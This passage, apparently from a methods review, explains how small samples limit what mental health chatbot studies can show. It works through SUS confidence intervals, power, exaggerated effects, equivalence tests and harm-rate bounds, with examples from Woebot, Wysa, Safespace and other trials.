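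Participants rated the alliance every week on a six-item scale derived from the WAI-SR. Neither the real source of the feedback nor the source they had been told about had a detectable effect on the ratings, even though, before treatment, 74% of the people screened had rated the course as more credible with human feedback.

The result does not show that the bonds were equal. The trial stopped early, with 263 participants across all six groups instead of the planned 480, and the researchers interpret the result as a failure to detect a difference. The deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), people told that a human had written their feedback gave an average of 46.5, and those told it was AI gave 26.5. No one had a conversation with a chatbot. The feedback was a weekly comment on homework, which is a small part of what a therapist does, and people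 who got no feedback improved about as much as those who did.

### How users describe chatbots

The ratings are much better evidence about how people talk about chatbots than about how chatbots compare with therapists. Tens of thousands of Woebot users said that the program liked and respected them, although its scripts reminded them that it wasn't a person. Users also talk this way without a questionnaire. In the first Woebot trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that participants called the chatbot "he", "a friend" and a "fun little dude".

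Beatty and colleagues searched the conversations of 950 Wysa users for signs of a bond. They found that 212 users expressed gratitude and counted 87 as addressing Wysa like a person, while 15 complained that it misunderstood them or repeated itself. "Thank you" was one of the search terms, so some of the gratitude may be ordinary politeness.

People's own descriptions can be more modest than their scores. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes a study in which Xu and colleagues asked users of Wysa and Woebot to keep diaries for four weeks. Participants described a connection that the researchers called a bond or "light bond". In the paper's own survey, people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. Frequent use might strengthen the bond, or people who feel a bond might come back more.

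The inventory also scores every increase in the bond as an improvement. One Wysa user wrote, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems". That user would probably have given high ratings on all four bond items, but a therapist who read the message might worry about how alone the person was.

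## What a small sample can and cannot show

In the invented study, twenty students gave the mood-support chatbot a mean score of 75 on the System Usability Scale (SUS), with a standard deviation of 20. The researcher can use these scores alone to estimate how much the mean would vary from one group of students to another.

### How precise a mean from twenty people is

The square of the standard deviation is called the variance, here 20² = 400. If the students answered independently, their variances add up, so the sum of twenty scores has a variance of 20 × 400 = 8,000. To get the mean, the researcher divides that sum by 20, which divides the variance by 20² and leaves 8,000 ÷ 400 = 20. The square root of 20 is 4.47. This is the standard error, which measures roughly how far a study's mean tends to lie from the true mean, the one the researcher would get by testing everyone in the population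 that the students came from. For n people,

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. For twenty people the multiplier is 2.09. It would be 1.96 for a very large sample, but here the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few answers, which adds uncertainty. The interval is

75 ± 2.09 × 4.47 = 75 ± 9.4, or about 66 to 84

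If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

This interval includes 68, the usual SUS benchmark, so the study has not shown that the chatbot is better than average. In the review by Pavão and colleagues, the middle half of text-based health chatbots scored between 73.4 and 83.1. The interval extends past both ends of that range, so the chatbot could be in the bottom quarter of its kind or the top quarter. The study does make very poor usability unlikely, because the bottom 15% of products score below 51.

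The table shows how the interval narrows with more people, if the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| People | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval | Interval around 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.8 | 12.7 | 62.3 to 87.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 65.6 to 84.4 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 67.5 to 82.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 71.0 to 79.0 |

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need about four times as many people to halve it. Even with 30 people, more than many chatbot studies have, the interval still barely includes 68.

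A standard deviation of 20 is slightly cautious. Lewis and Sauro report estimates from 16.8 to 22.5 in *Sample Sizes for Comparing SUS to a Benchmark* and treat 17.7 as typical. Using 17.7 reduces the interval's half-width for twenty people from 9.4 to 8.3, but the interval still includes the benchmark.

Lewis and Sauro also point out that someone who only wants to know whether a product beats a benchmark can use a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. With 20 students, the mean score would have to be about 75.7 to pass, so the chatbot narrowly fails this test too. Assuming a standard deviation of 20, a study would need 46 people for an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot beats the benchmark if its true score were 7.5 points above it, and 101 people if its true score were five points above.

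The formula is less reliable for very small groups, because SUS scores can't exceed 100 and tend to bunch near the top. In *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting*, Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues (2021) give the example of five people who score 97.5, 97.5, 97.5, 80 and 80. The 95% interval for the mean runs from about 79 to 102. Cutting it off at 100 removes only impossible values, so the shorter interval is just as likely to contain the true mean. They are mistaken in objecting that it would do so less than 95% of the time. But they are right that a symmetrical interval suits lopsided scores badly, and the lower end may also be in the wrong place. For groups of ten or fewer, they propose intervals based on resampling the observed scores or on Bayesian statistics, which don't have to be symmetrical.

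### Comparing two chatbots

The difference between two means is less precise than a single mean because both means are uncertain. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2 ÷ n). In *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, the median sample for tests of LLM-based client tools was 42 people. If a study of that size had 21 people rate one chatbot on the SUS and 21 rate another, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference would be 20 × √(2 ÷ 21) = 6.2 points.

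Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when the chatbots were equal. With 21 people per group, the difference must be more than about two standard errors, or 12.5 points. That is an effect size of d = 0.62 (the difference divided by the standard deviation).

Now suppose that one chatbot really is 10 points better (d = 0.5). If the study were repeated many times, the differences would scatter around 10 points, and only about 35% would reach the 12.5 points needed for significance. This percentage is the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

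| True difference (d) | In SUS points | Power with 21 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 10% | 394 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 16% | 176 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 35% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 72% | 26 |

To choose a sample size, researchers have to guess how much the chatbots differ. Fitrianie and colleagues offer a guide for the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ), based on differences between the 29 agents in their reference set. For usability, half of the pairs differed by less than d = 0.46, a difference that takes 75 people per group to detect with 80% power. A quarter differed by less than 0.25, which takes 252 per group. (The paper doesn't specify that these numbers are per group.) The reference set includes C-3PO from *Star Wars*, a real dog, a fish and a zombie, so two chatbots built on similar language models probably differ less than most of these pairs.

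Researchers need far fewer participants if everyone tries both chatbots. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, 34 people in total give 80% power to detect a difference of d = 0.5, compared with 128 if each chatbot is tried by a separate group. However, the first chatbot may affect what people think of the second.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With 21 people per group, an observed difference between the two chatbots is significant only if it exceeds d = 0.62. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction is at least double that size. On average, significant results would be about 2.6 times too large, so a true advantage of 6 SUS points would appear as nearly 16.

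Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this average the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude). They also calculate the Type S error rate, the share of significant results that have the wrong sign and so favour the worse chatbot. In this example, it is only one or two in a hundred. With 80% power, the average exaggeration among significant results is only 12%. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and that wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

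"Beyond Power Calculations", a 2014 paper by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, discusses a published study in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. The paper treats two points as a generous estimate of the true difference, because political opinion moves so little during a campaign. If the true difference was two points, the study had 6% power. A statistically significant result would have exaggerated the difference nearly tenfold on average and had a 24% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

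Calculating whether a sample is large enough requires an estimate of the true effect from outside the study. Using the study's own result would be circular, because an exaggerated effect makes the sample look large enough. Relying on that result can also make the next study too small. A team that plans around a published d of 0.8 will recruit 26 people per group, but if the true effect is 0.3, the team will have less than a 20% chance of detecting it.

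*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two measures are less useful for planning and interpreting studies than Gelman and Carlin suggest. It recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant, which is 0.62 in the example. Researchers can calculate it without guessing the true effect. A reader who sees a significant d of 0.7 from 42 people then knows that a much smaller effect would not have been significant.

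Small studies exaggerate effects when only significant results are selected for publication. If every team published whatever it found, some small studies would overstate the effect and others would understate it, so their average would be about right.

### The 2017 Woebot trial

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* describes the first Woebot trial. People still quote the trial's effect on depression, d = 0.44. The trial had 34 students in the Woebot group and 36 in the comparison group, who received a link to an ebook about depression.

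For groups of 34 and 36, the standard error of d is about √(1/34 + 1/36) = 0.24. Two standard errors on either side of 0.44 give an interval from about 0 to 0.9. By this simple calculation, the result is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. It would also narrowly miss significance, which requires an observed d of about 0.48 with groups of this size.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues nevertheless reported a significant result, because they used an analysis of covariance, which compares final scores after allowing for each person's starting score. Students who start out more depressed tend to finish more depressed, whichever group they are in. The analysis removes this source of spread in the final scores, which has nothing to do with Woebot. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, for example, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 times the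 original, and the interval shrinks by a fifth. The adjustment also corrects for an uneven start. Among the students in the trial's baseline table, the Woebot group started with a slightly worse average on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire (14.30, compared with 13.25).

After adjustment, the final averages were 11.14 for Woebot and 13.67 for the ebook, a difference of 2.53 points. Their standard errors were 0.71 and 0.81, so the standard error of the difference is about √(0.71² + 0.81²) = 1.08, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.7 points. Dividing by the starting standard deviation of about 6 gives a range for d of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. This range is narrower than the simple interval and excludes zero, but it is still consistent with either a trivial benefit or a large one.

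The adjusted analysis is the better one, provided the researchers chose it before seeing the results. Readers can't check whether they did, because Fitzpatrick and colleagues treated the trial as exempt from public registration.

The adjusted result also depends on how Fitzpatrick and colleagues handled missing answers. The ebook group lost 31% of its members and the Woebot group lost 9%. The researchers filled in the missing scores with estimates, assuming that the recorded data could predict them adequately. They describe this as an analysis of all 70 students, but they report 48 degrees of freedom, the number a standard analysis of 51 people would give.

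The trial probably had less power than its authors believed. They calculated that 70 people would give 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.4. A simple comparison would have had about 38% power, and the adjusted analysis would have reached 80% only if starting and final scores correlated at about 0.8. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 0.44. But Kuta and colleagues found a similar effect (0.47) for a different therapy chatbot compared with no treatment, so a moderate effect is plausible for such chatbots.

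### Reading "no significant difference" as equality

Suppose the two chatbots, with 21 users each, average 75 and 72 on the SUS. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 15 points, so the first chatbot could be much better than the second or quite a lot worse. The difference isn't significant, but researchers can't conclude from this that the chatbots are equally usable.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still consider this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Repeating a small study doesn't help, because two teams can almost always both find "no difference"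 if their samples are small enough, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*.

Researchers can show that a difference is too small to matter, though they can't prove that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, they first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, for example 10 SUS points in either direction. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10, which would rule out differences that large. (The interval is 90% because there are two tests, one for each direction, and each allows a 5% chance of error.) In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −7 to 13, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

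With 21 people per group and this standard deviation, the study could not have shown equivalence within 10 points. Even if both chatbots had averaged exactly 75, the 90% interval for the difference between them would have run from −10.4 to 10.4 points. Lakens calculated that if two chatbots really are equal, researchers need 70 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within d = 0.5, and 191 per group for a margin of 0.3.

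Neither the trial of Fido nor the trial of Limbic's app found an advantage over written material, but the Limbic trial is stronger evidence against one. With Fido's 81 participants, the 95% interval for the effect size d would extend about 0.44 on either side of the result, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. With Limbic's 540, the interval would extend about 0.17 (somewhat more after dropout) on either side of a difference of almost zero, so even a fairly small advantage is unlikely.

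Claims that two treatments work equally well sometimes have even less support. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot appeared "noninferior" to clinician-led group CBT. That conclusion came from comparing average scores before and after treatment and the number of people with raised depression scores. The trial's report gave no effect size or significance test for the comparison.

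### Correlations from thirty people

Researchers often want to know whether people who like a chatbot also benefit from it. Suppose that in a study of 30 people, satisfaction and improvement in depression have a correlation of r = 0.4. The interval around a correlation isn't symmetrical, because correlations can't exceed 1, so statisticians first convert r to a scale on which the uncertainty is roughly even:

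z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 0.42

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), which is 0.19 for 30 people. This gives a 95% interval for z of 0.05 to 0.80, which converts to 0.05 to 0.66 for r. At 0.05, satisfaction would be almost unrelated to improvement, while at 0.66 it would account for 44% of the differences in improvement (0.66²). With 100 people, the interval for r would be 0.22 to 0.55, which still ranges from a weak relationship to a strong one.

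Small samples can also exaggerate correlations. With 30 people, only correlations above about 0.36 are significant, so if the true value is 0.2, any significant positive result will overstate it by at least 80%. If a researcher correlates satisfaction, trust, alliance and age with improvement and reports only the strongest correlation, it is probably the one that chance inflated most.

### Testing many subscales

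The same problem arises when researchers use a questionnaire with many parts. The ASAQ produces 24 separate scores. If two chatbots are identical and a researcher compares them on all 24, each test has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

In practice the scores are correlated, which usually makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than 71%, but the average number of false positives is still 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. The researcher might then report that one chatbot is "more coherent" and build a theory on a difference that arose by chance.

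The simplest way to limit false positives when testing many scores is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 24 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.002, which makes real differences harder to detect. A study with 64 people per group has 80% power to detect a difference of d = 0.5 if it tests a single score, but just under 40% power for each score if it tests 24. Researchers with a small sample do better to choose one or two main scores in advance and treat the others as sources of ideas for later research.

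The Woebot trial had four main outcomes, covering depression, anxiety, and positive and negative feelings, and only depression showed a significant difference. Fitzpatrick and colleagues write that this result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, with a corrected P of 0.04. P is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true effect, and the correction can be done by multiplying it by the number of tests, in this case four. The abstract gives the uncorrected P as 0.01, which matches the corrected value of 0.04. But the results section and table give it as 0.017, which becomes 0.068 after correction and is not significant.

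The researchers also examined how each of the nine PHQ-9 items changed within the Woebot group. The item on restlessness or slowed movement had an effect size of d = 2.09, more than three times the next largest, while feeling down, a core symptom of depression, had an effect size of only 0.14. This analysis involved nine tests on at most 34 people, with no comparison group, so the large figure is more likely to be a fluke or an error than a real effect of Woebot.

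### Inferring safety when nobody reports harm

If 42 people use a chatbot and none of them reports harm, a rate of harm above 7% is unlikely. The study can't rule out lower rates, so it doesn't show that the chatbot is safe. If the true rate is p, the probability that none of the 42 people is harmed is (1 − p)⁴². For a rate of 7%, this is 0.93⁴², or about 5%. If the rate were 1 in 100, about two thirds of studies this size would have no cases of harm, but there would be about 1,000 cases among 100,000 users.

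A shortcut for this upper limit is the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of people:

3 ÷ 42 = 0.071, or about 7%

By this rule, researchers would need 3,000 people without a single case to show that harm affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the rule to meet regulatory requirements, including for subgroups of patients. Subgroups matter for chatbots because the people at greatest risk may be a small part of the sample. If only six of the 42 had severe depression, seeing no cases among them would be compatible with a harm rate of up to 39% in that group. This figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), because the rule of three is accurate only for samples above about 30. The exact formula also works for other levels of confidence, and *Statistical design considerations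 for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for early trials. At 99% confidence, the limit for all 42 people rises from 7% to 10%.

These limits assume that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed people. Many chatbot studies would do badly on thoroughness. In *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, only 18% of studies had safety protocols for detecting risk, and 16% had them for potentially harmful content. Therabot's staff read its messages and stepped in 28 times. A satisfaction questionnaire might have picked up few or none of those incidents.

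### Why more people don't remove bias

All these calculations concern random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is an error that pushes every study of the same design in the same direction, and recruiting more people in the same way leaves it unchanged. Statisticians combine the two as

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose that all users of a chatbot would give it a mean SUS score of 65, but those who dislike it tend to ignore the questionnaire, so the people who answer average 75, a bias of 10 points. With 20 answers, the sampling error is about 4.5 points, and the typical total error is √(10² + 4.5²), or about 11 points. With 2,000 answers, the total is still about 10. The larger study also looks more convincing, because its 95% interval runs only from about 74 to 76, even though the true score is 65.

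The 36,070 ratings in the Woebot bond study by Darcy and colleagues give an average alliance score of 3.36, with a 95% margin of error below 0.01. But only a fifth of eligible users answered. If the rest would have rated Woebot half a point lower, the average for all eligible users would be 2.96, a shift more than 40 times the margin of error.

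## When few participants are enough

Most researchers know that a mean score from a dozen people is imprecise. They give several reasons for testing so few, and some are good, as long as the researchers claim no more than their reason supports.

### Five users and the problems they find

Many designers believe that five users are enough to find most of a product's usability problems. The belief goes back to Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. If one user reveals the average problem with probability p, they reasoned, then n users reveal this share of all the problems:

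share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user independently has probability p of finding a problem, all n users miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the studies that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, p averaged 0.31. At that value, there is an 84% chance that at least one of five users finds the problem, but this chance depends heavily on p.

| Chance that one user reveals a problem (p) | 5 users | 10 users | 20 users |
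|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The average value of p, the chance that one person finds a given problem, comes from 11 products. For six of them, evaluators inspected the interface without any users. Values ranged from 0.12 for a suite of office programs to 0.58 for a banking system that specialists had inspected. At 0.12, five users would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tried the office programs and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person, so testing more people would probably have revealed more problems.

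Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of each extra user against the value of the problems found, and put the best number at 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. The advice to use about five was for teams that test a design, fix it and test it again, since fixes often introduce new problems. Nielsen and Landauer did not conclude that five users make a thorough test, and a team that tests five people once and publishes the result skips the fixing and retesting.

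Using one value of p also makes small tests look more thorough than they are. Suppose half of a chatbot's problems have a p of 0.60 and half a p of 0.02, for an average of 0.31. Five users will find 99% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall, instead of the 84% predicted from the average. Nielsen and Landauer cite research by Robert Virzi in which users were much more likely to reveal severe problems than minor ones, which would make the missed problems less worrying, but a mental health chatbot's most harmful replies may also be its rarest.

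The number of problems a small test finds also depends on which users happen to be in it. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%, so a team that tests only five people can't tell whether it has found nearly all the problems or about half. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

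Even so, finding problems takes fewer people than estimating a score, because a single case shows that a problem exists. If one person in five can't find the emergency number, the designers should move it, even if the other four had no trouble. A mean score has to represent people who weren't in the study, and with five people and a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval for a mean SUS score extends 25 points on either side. The formula also assumes that an experimenter is watching, because a problem is found only if a user runs into it and the experimenter notices. It therefore doesn't apply when five people only fill in the SUS afterwards.

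LLM-based chatbots fit the formula poorly because each user has a different conversation. Every user can see a badly placed button, but some bad replies appear only when a user raises a particular subject. Suppose one user in ten mentions panic attacks, the chatbot tells one in five of those users to avoid whatever sets them off, and an observer recognises this as bad advice half the time. Then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and a test with five users has about a 5% chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 160 users. The list of possible problems is also open-ended and changes whenever the company updates the model.

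Researchers can improve these odds by writing the difficult messages themselves. If they raise panic attacks in every conversation, p rises to 0.10 and 20 conversations have an 88% chance of exposing the bad advice. Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* before giving their chatbot to students. They turned 100 posts from mental health forums on Reddit into test messages and found that some replies contained gibberish and others hinted at a diagnosis. Six university counsellors also tried the chatbot, and the team used their comments to rewrite part of the chatbot's response to suicide risk. Six people were enough for that purpose because they knew what a good response looked like.

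### Twelve people and a clear winner

Researchers sometimes justify a sample of about 12 by saying that average SUS scores become stable at that size. They usually cite *A Comparison of Questionnaires for Assessing Website Usability* (Tullis and Stetson, 2004), but that study didn't test this. It asked 123 employees of a financial company to do two tasks, such as finding a share's highest price in the past year, on each of two finance websites. Each person rated both sites on one of five questionnaires, including the SUS, and all five showed a clear preference for the same site.

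Tullis and Stetson then drew random subsamples of 6 to 14 people and checked how often a subsample also showed a significant preference for that site. With six people, this happened 30–40% of the time, whichever questionnaire they used. With eight people, it happened about 75% of the time on the SUS. They concluded that, under the conditions of their study, reasonably reliable results require at least 12 to 14 people.

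So the study shows how many people it took to pick the better of two sites that differed a lot, not how many it takes for an average score to stabilize. Even for picking the better site, the test was lenient, because only about 25 people used each questionnaire and a subsample of 14 included more than half of the people whose result it was supposed to reproduce.

Two similar chatbots would be much harder to tell apart. If 12 people rate both, and the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 20 SUS points, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points. If the true difference is five points, the chance is only about 12%, and the researchers would need 128 people to raise it to 80%.

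### Twelve by custom

Twelve is also a common sample size in practice. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined all 465 papers from the 2014 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Among the 560 studies in those papers that reported a sample size, the most common was 12, used in 57 studies, and the median was 18. About 70% had fewer than 30 participants.

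Customary sample sizes can be a reasonable guide if earlier researchers chose them for good reasons, but Caine's figures suggest that convenience also played a part. After she removed extreme cases, the median was 15 participants for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones. The questions researchers ask online don't obviously need five times as many people, but online participants are easier to recruit.

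Caine warns against relying on convention alone to set sample size, but also criticises reviewers who reject a paper because the sample feels "too small". No threshold separates valid samples from invalid ones, so reviewers should ask whether the sample was large enough for the claim being made.

Many of the CHI experiments would fail that test. When people tried every version of a product in person, the average sample was 17. Caine calculates that a study of this size, with two versions, has 49% power to detect a large effect, but that figure fits a medium effect (d = 0.5). For a large effect (d = 0.8), power would be about 87%. A typical experiment therefore had only an even chance of detecting a medium difference.

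### Feasibility studies and cautious first steps

A feasibility study tests whether researchers can run a larger study, so it doesn't need enough people to show that the treatment works. Pavão and colleagues recommend such studies before randomised trials of health chatbots, because poor usability could spoil a trial's health results. Researchers don't always use the terms "pilot study" and "feasibility study" consistently. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) reports that health research has formal definitions and reporting checklists for both, while human-computer interaction research rarely explains what they are for.

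In 2005 the statistician Steven Julious proposed a rule of thumb of 12 people per group for pilot studies, partly because precision improves quickly up to about that size and more slowly afterwards. On the SUS, with a standard deviation of 20, going from 6 people to 12 reduces the margin of error for a group's mean from 21 points to 13, while going from 12 to 18 reduces it only to 10.

Two groups of 12 can show whether the software crashes, whether people understand the questions and roughly how many finish. If 18 of the 24 people finish, the 95% interval for the completion rate is about 55% to 88%. A very low completion rate is then unlikely, but the number of people the main trial should recruit is still very uncertain.

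The groups can also provide a rough standard deviation for planning that trial. With 12 people per group, an estimate of 20 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 28. A trial that seemed to need 64 people per group might therefore need as few as 40 or as many as 130. The pilot is too small to show whether the chatbot helps. The difference between the groups' mean SUS scores would have a margin of error of about 17 points, and the margin on a symptom scale would be just as large relative to that scale's standard deviation.

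Another good reason to start small is that LLM-based chatbots are unpredictable, so researchers should try them on a few closely supervised people before giving them to hundreds. Some conditions are also rare, and some patients are too ill to take part. Caine writes that researchers who face such limits are usually advised to report both the sample size that a power calculation recommends and the one they achieved, and to explain the gap.

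These reasons justify the size of the study but don't make its results more precise. If a study is too small to answer its question, even its few participants have taken a risk for nothing. Cautious researchers also tend to exclude the people they know least about. Pinna and colleagues let counsellors decide which students were safe to invite, then excluded anyone who scored above 20 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire or reported any thoughts of self-harm. That was sensible for a first test, but the study therefore provides no evidence about how the chatbot treats students in those groups.

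### Three small studies and what they claimed

In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that reads the user's facial expressions through a camera and adjusts its replies. Five people from their lab who had not helped build it looked at emotional pictures and talked to the chatbot about them for five minutes. They then filled in the SUS, a scale of perceived empathy and three parts of a questionnaire designed for rating robots.

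The researchers present this as an early check that the system works, and five people were enough for that purpose. The log of one session showed that the software labeled a participant's expression as angry just after the participant had written about feeling moved. The chatbot also invented details about physical activity. It is useful to find such faults before strangers use the system.

The scales added little. Cronbach's alpha for the SUS was 0.65, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.96, which is compatible with anything from almost no consistency to nearly perfect consistency. Stacchio and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are unstable, but they still write that their findings suggest reading facial expressions improves perceived empathy. Nobody tried the chatbot without the camera, so the study couldn't have shown an improvement however many people took part.

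Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality*, aimed for 100 participants and analysed 33. Their chatbot assesses personality and doesn't offer support, but the study faced the same statistical problem as many mental health studies. Each person had 20 short conversations with the chatbot and then filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire. The researchers compared the two sets of scores on five traits.

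The researchers had set a minimum of 30 people, which gives reasonable power to detect a medium difference when everyone completes both assessments. Scores differed significantly on two traits. The researchers call the other three "statistically equivalent" but report no equivalence test. For conscientiousness, the P value of 0.084 implies a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from about 0.02 to 0.61. This would show equivalence only if they had decided beforehand that a difference of more than 0.6 didn't matter. They acknowledge that low power may explain this result, but their conclusion still lists conscientiousness as equivalent.

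Equal average scores wouldn't show that the chatbot could replace the questionnaire, because the two methods could still produce different scores for each person. The correlations between them are more relevant, and they ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. With 33 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

Pinna and colleagues describe their Safespace study as a feasibility study, and its most useful findings are about feasibility. Counsellors at a Swiss university offered the app to 100 students, of whom 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey and 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse. Only six answered the final survey. The researchers had promised anonymity and collected no email addresses, so they couldn't send reminders. Students also complained that installation was complicated and asked for notifications because they forgot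 about the app.

A team planning a trial could use all of these findings. If one in five invited students becomes an active user, a trial that needs 128 active users would have to invite about 640 students, or between 440 and 960 allowing for sampling error. The findings will also remain useful after the software is out of date. The study began in March 2024 with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so its evidence about the quality of the replies was already old when the paper appeared in June 2026.

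The comparisons between students are much weaker. Pinna and colleagues say that they ran no inferential tests because the sample was small, but they report one (P = 0.049), comparing how often students with higher and lower depression scores opened up emotionally to the chatbot. Only students who had opened up at least once were included, which pushes both groups' figures towards 100%. The abstract lists eight students in the higher group and twelve in the lower one, but the results section reverses these numbers. In a sample of 20, moving a few people between groups could easily mean that a result so close to the 0.05 threshold is no longer significant.

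### Getting more from a small sample

The easiest improvement is to explain the sample size. In *Sample Size Justification* (2022), Lakens describes six possible explanations. Researchers may have measured almost everyone in the population, run out of time or money, aimed for a certain power, aimed for a certain precision, followed a rule of thumb, or had no reason, in which case they should say so. An honest explanation takes one paragraph, though it may give a hostile reviewer an excuse to reject the paper.

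Researchers who want to compare two chatbots can have everyone try both. The standard deviation of the differences between people's two ratings is

standard deviation of one rating × √(2 × (1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the ratings. If the standard deviation is 20 and r is 0.5, this is 20 × √1 = 20. With 20 people, the margin of error for the mean difference is 2.09 × 20 ÷ √20, or about 9 points. If ten people tried one chatbot and ten tried the other, it would be about 19 points. Comparing each person with themselves removes the differences between generous and harsh raters, so the gain grows as the correlation rises. If r is 0.8, the margin falls to about 6 points.

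When each participant tries both chatbots, each session takes twice as long. Half of the participants should start with one chatbot and half with the other, in case the first affects opinions of the second. Matšenas and colleagues always put the conversations before the questionnaire, so they can't rule out an effect of order. The method works better for impressions than for symptoms, because someone whose mood has improved after a month with one chatbot can't return to their earlier mood before trying the other.

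When assessing a single chatbot, researchers can choose the sample size based on how precise the result needs to be. With a standard deviation of 20, a margin of error of 10 SUS points takes about 18 participants, and a margin of 5 takes about 64. Researchers have to guess how much people's scores will vary, but not how good the chatbot is. The calculation may show, however, that a team can't recruit enough participants for the precision it wants.

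Bayesian methods combine a study's results with a prior, which describes what the researchers believed before they saw the data. In the invented study of twenty students, the mean SUS score was 75 and the ordinary 95% interval ran from about 66 to 84. Suppose the researcher's prior comes from earlier text-based health chatbots and is centred on 78 with a standard deviation of 7. The combined estimate is about 76, with an interval from 68.5 to 83.

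That interval excludes the usual benchmark of 68, whereas the ordinary interval included it. But if the same students' answers are combined with a prior for products in general, centred on 68 with a standard deviation of 13, the interval runs from 66 to 83 and includes the benchmark. Researchers who use this method should therefore publish the prior, explain where it came from and show how the result changes with a different one. A prior based on published scores will also be too high if researchers tend not to publish low ones.

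Several small teams can pool their results. Suppose that a chatbot's true mean score varies between universities with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that students' scores within each university have a standard deviation of 20. If one university tests 100 students, the standard error of the estimated mean for universities in general is √(5² + 20² ÷ 100), or about 5.4 points. If five universities test 20 students each, it is √(5² ÷ 5 + 20² ÷ 100) = 3 points, because the result depends less on any one campus. But the teams have to agree on one scale and one version of the chatbot, and each may need its own ethical approval.

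When a sample is too small to estimate a score well, interviews and usage logs can still help explain it. In the Safespace study, 19 students gave feedback in conversations with counsellors, more than three times as many as answered the final survey. Interviewers often continue until participants stop raising anything new, a point known as saturation. Caine notes that researchers can't predict when they will reach it and have trouble proving that they did. Reading transcripts also takes far longer than adding up SUS scores, and researchers may not be allowed to see the most informative records. Pinna and colleagues knew when students used the chatbot and how much they wrote, but couldn't check whether its replies were good because the conversations were kept private.

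## How self-reports are distorted and who is missing

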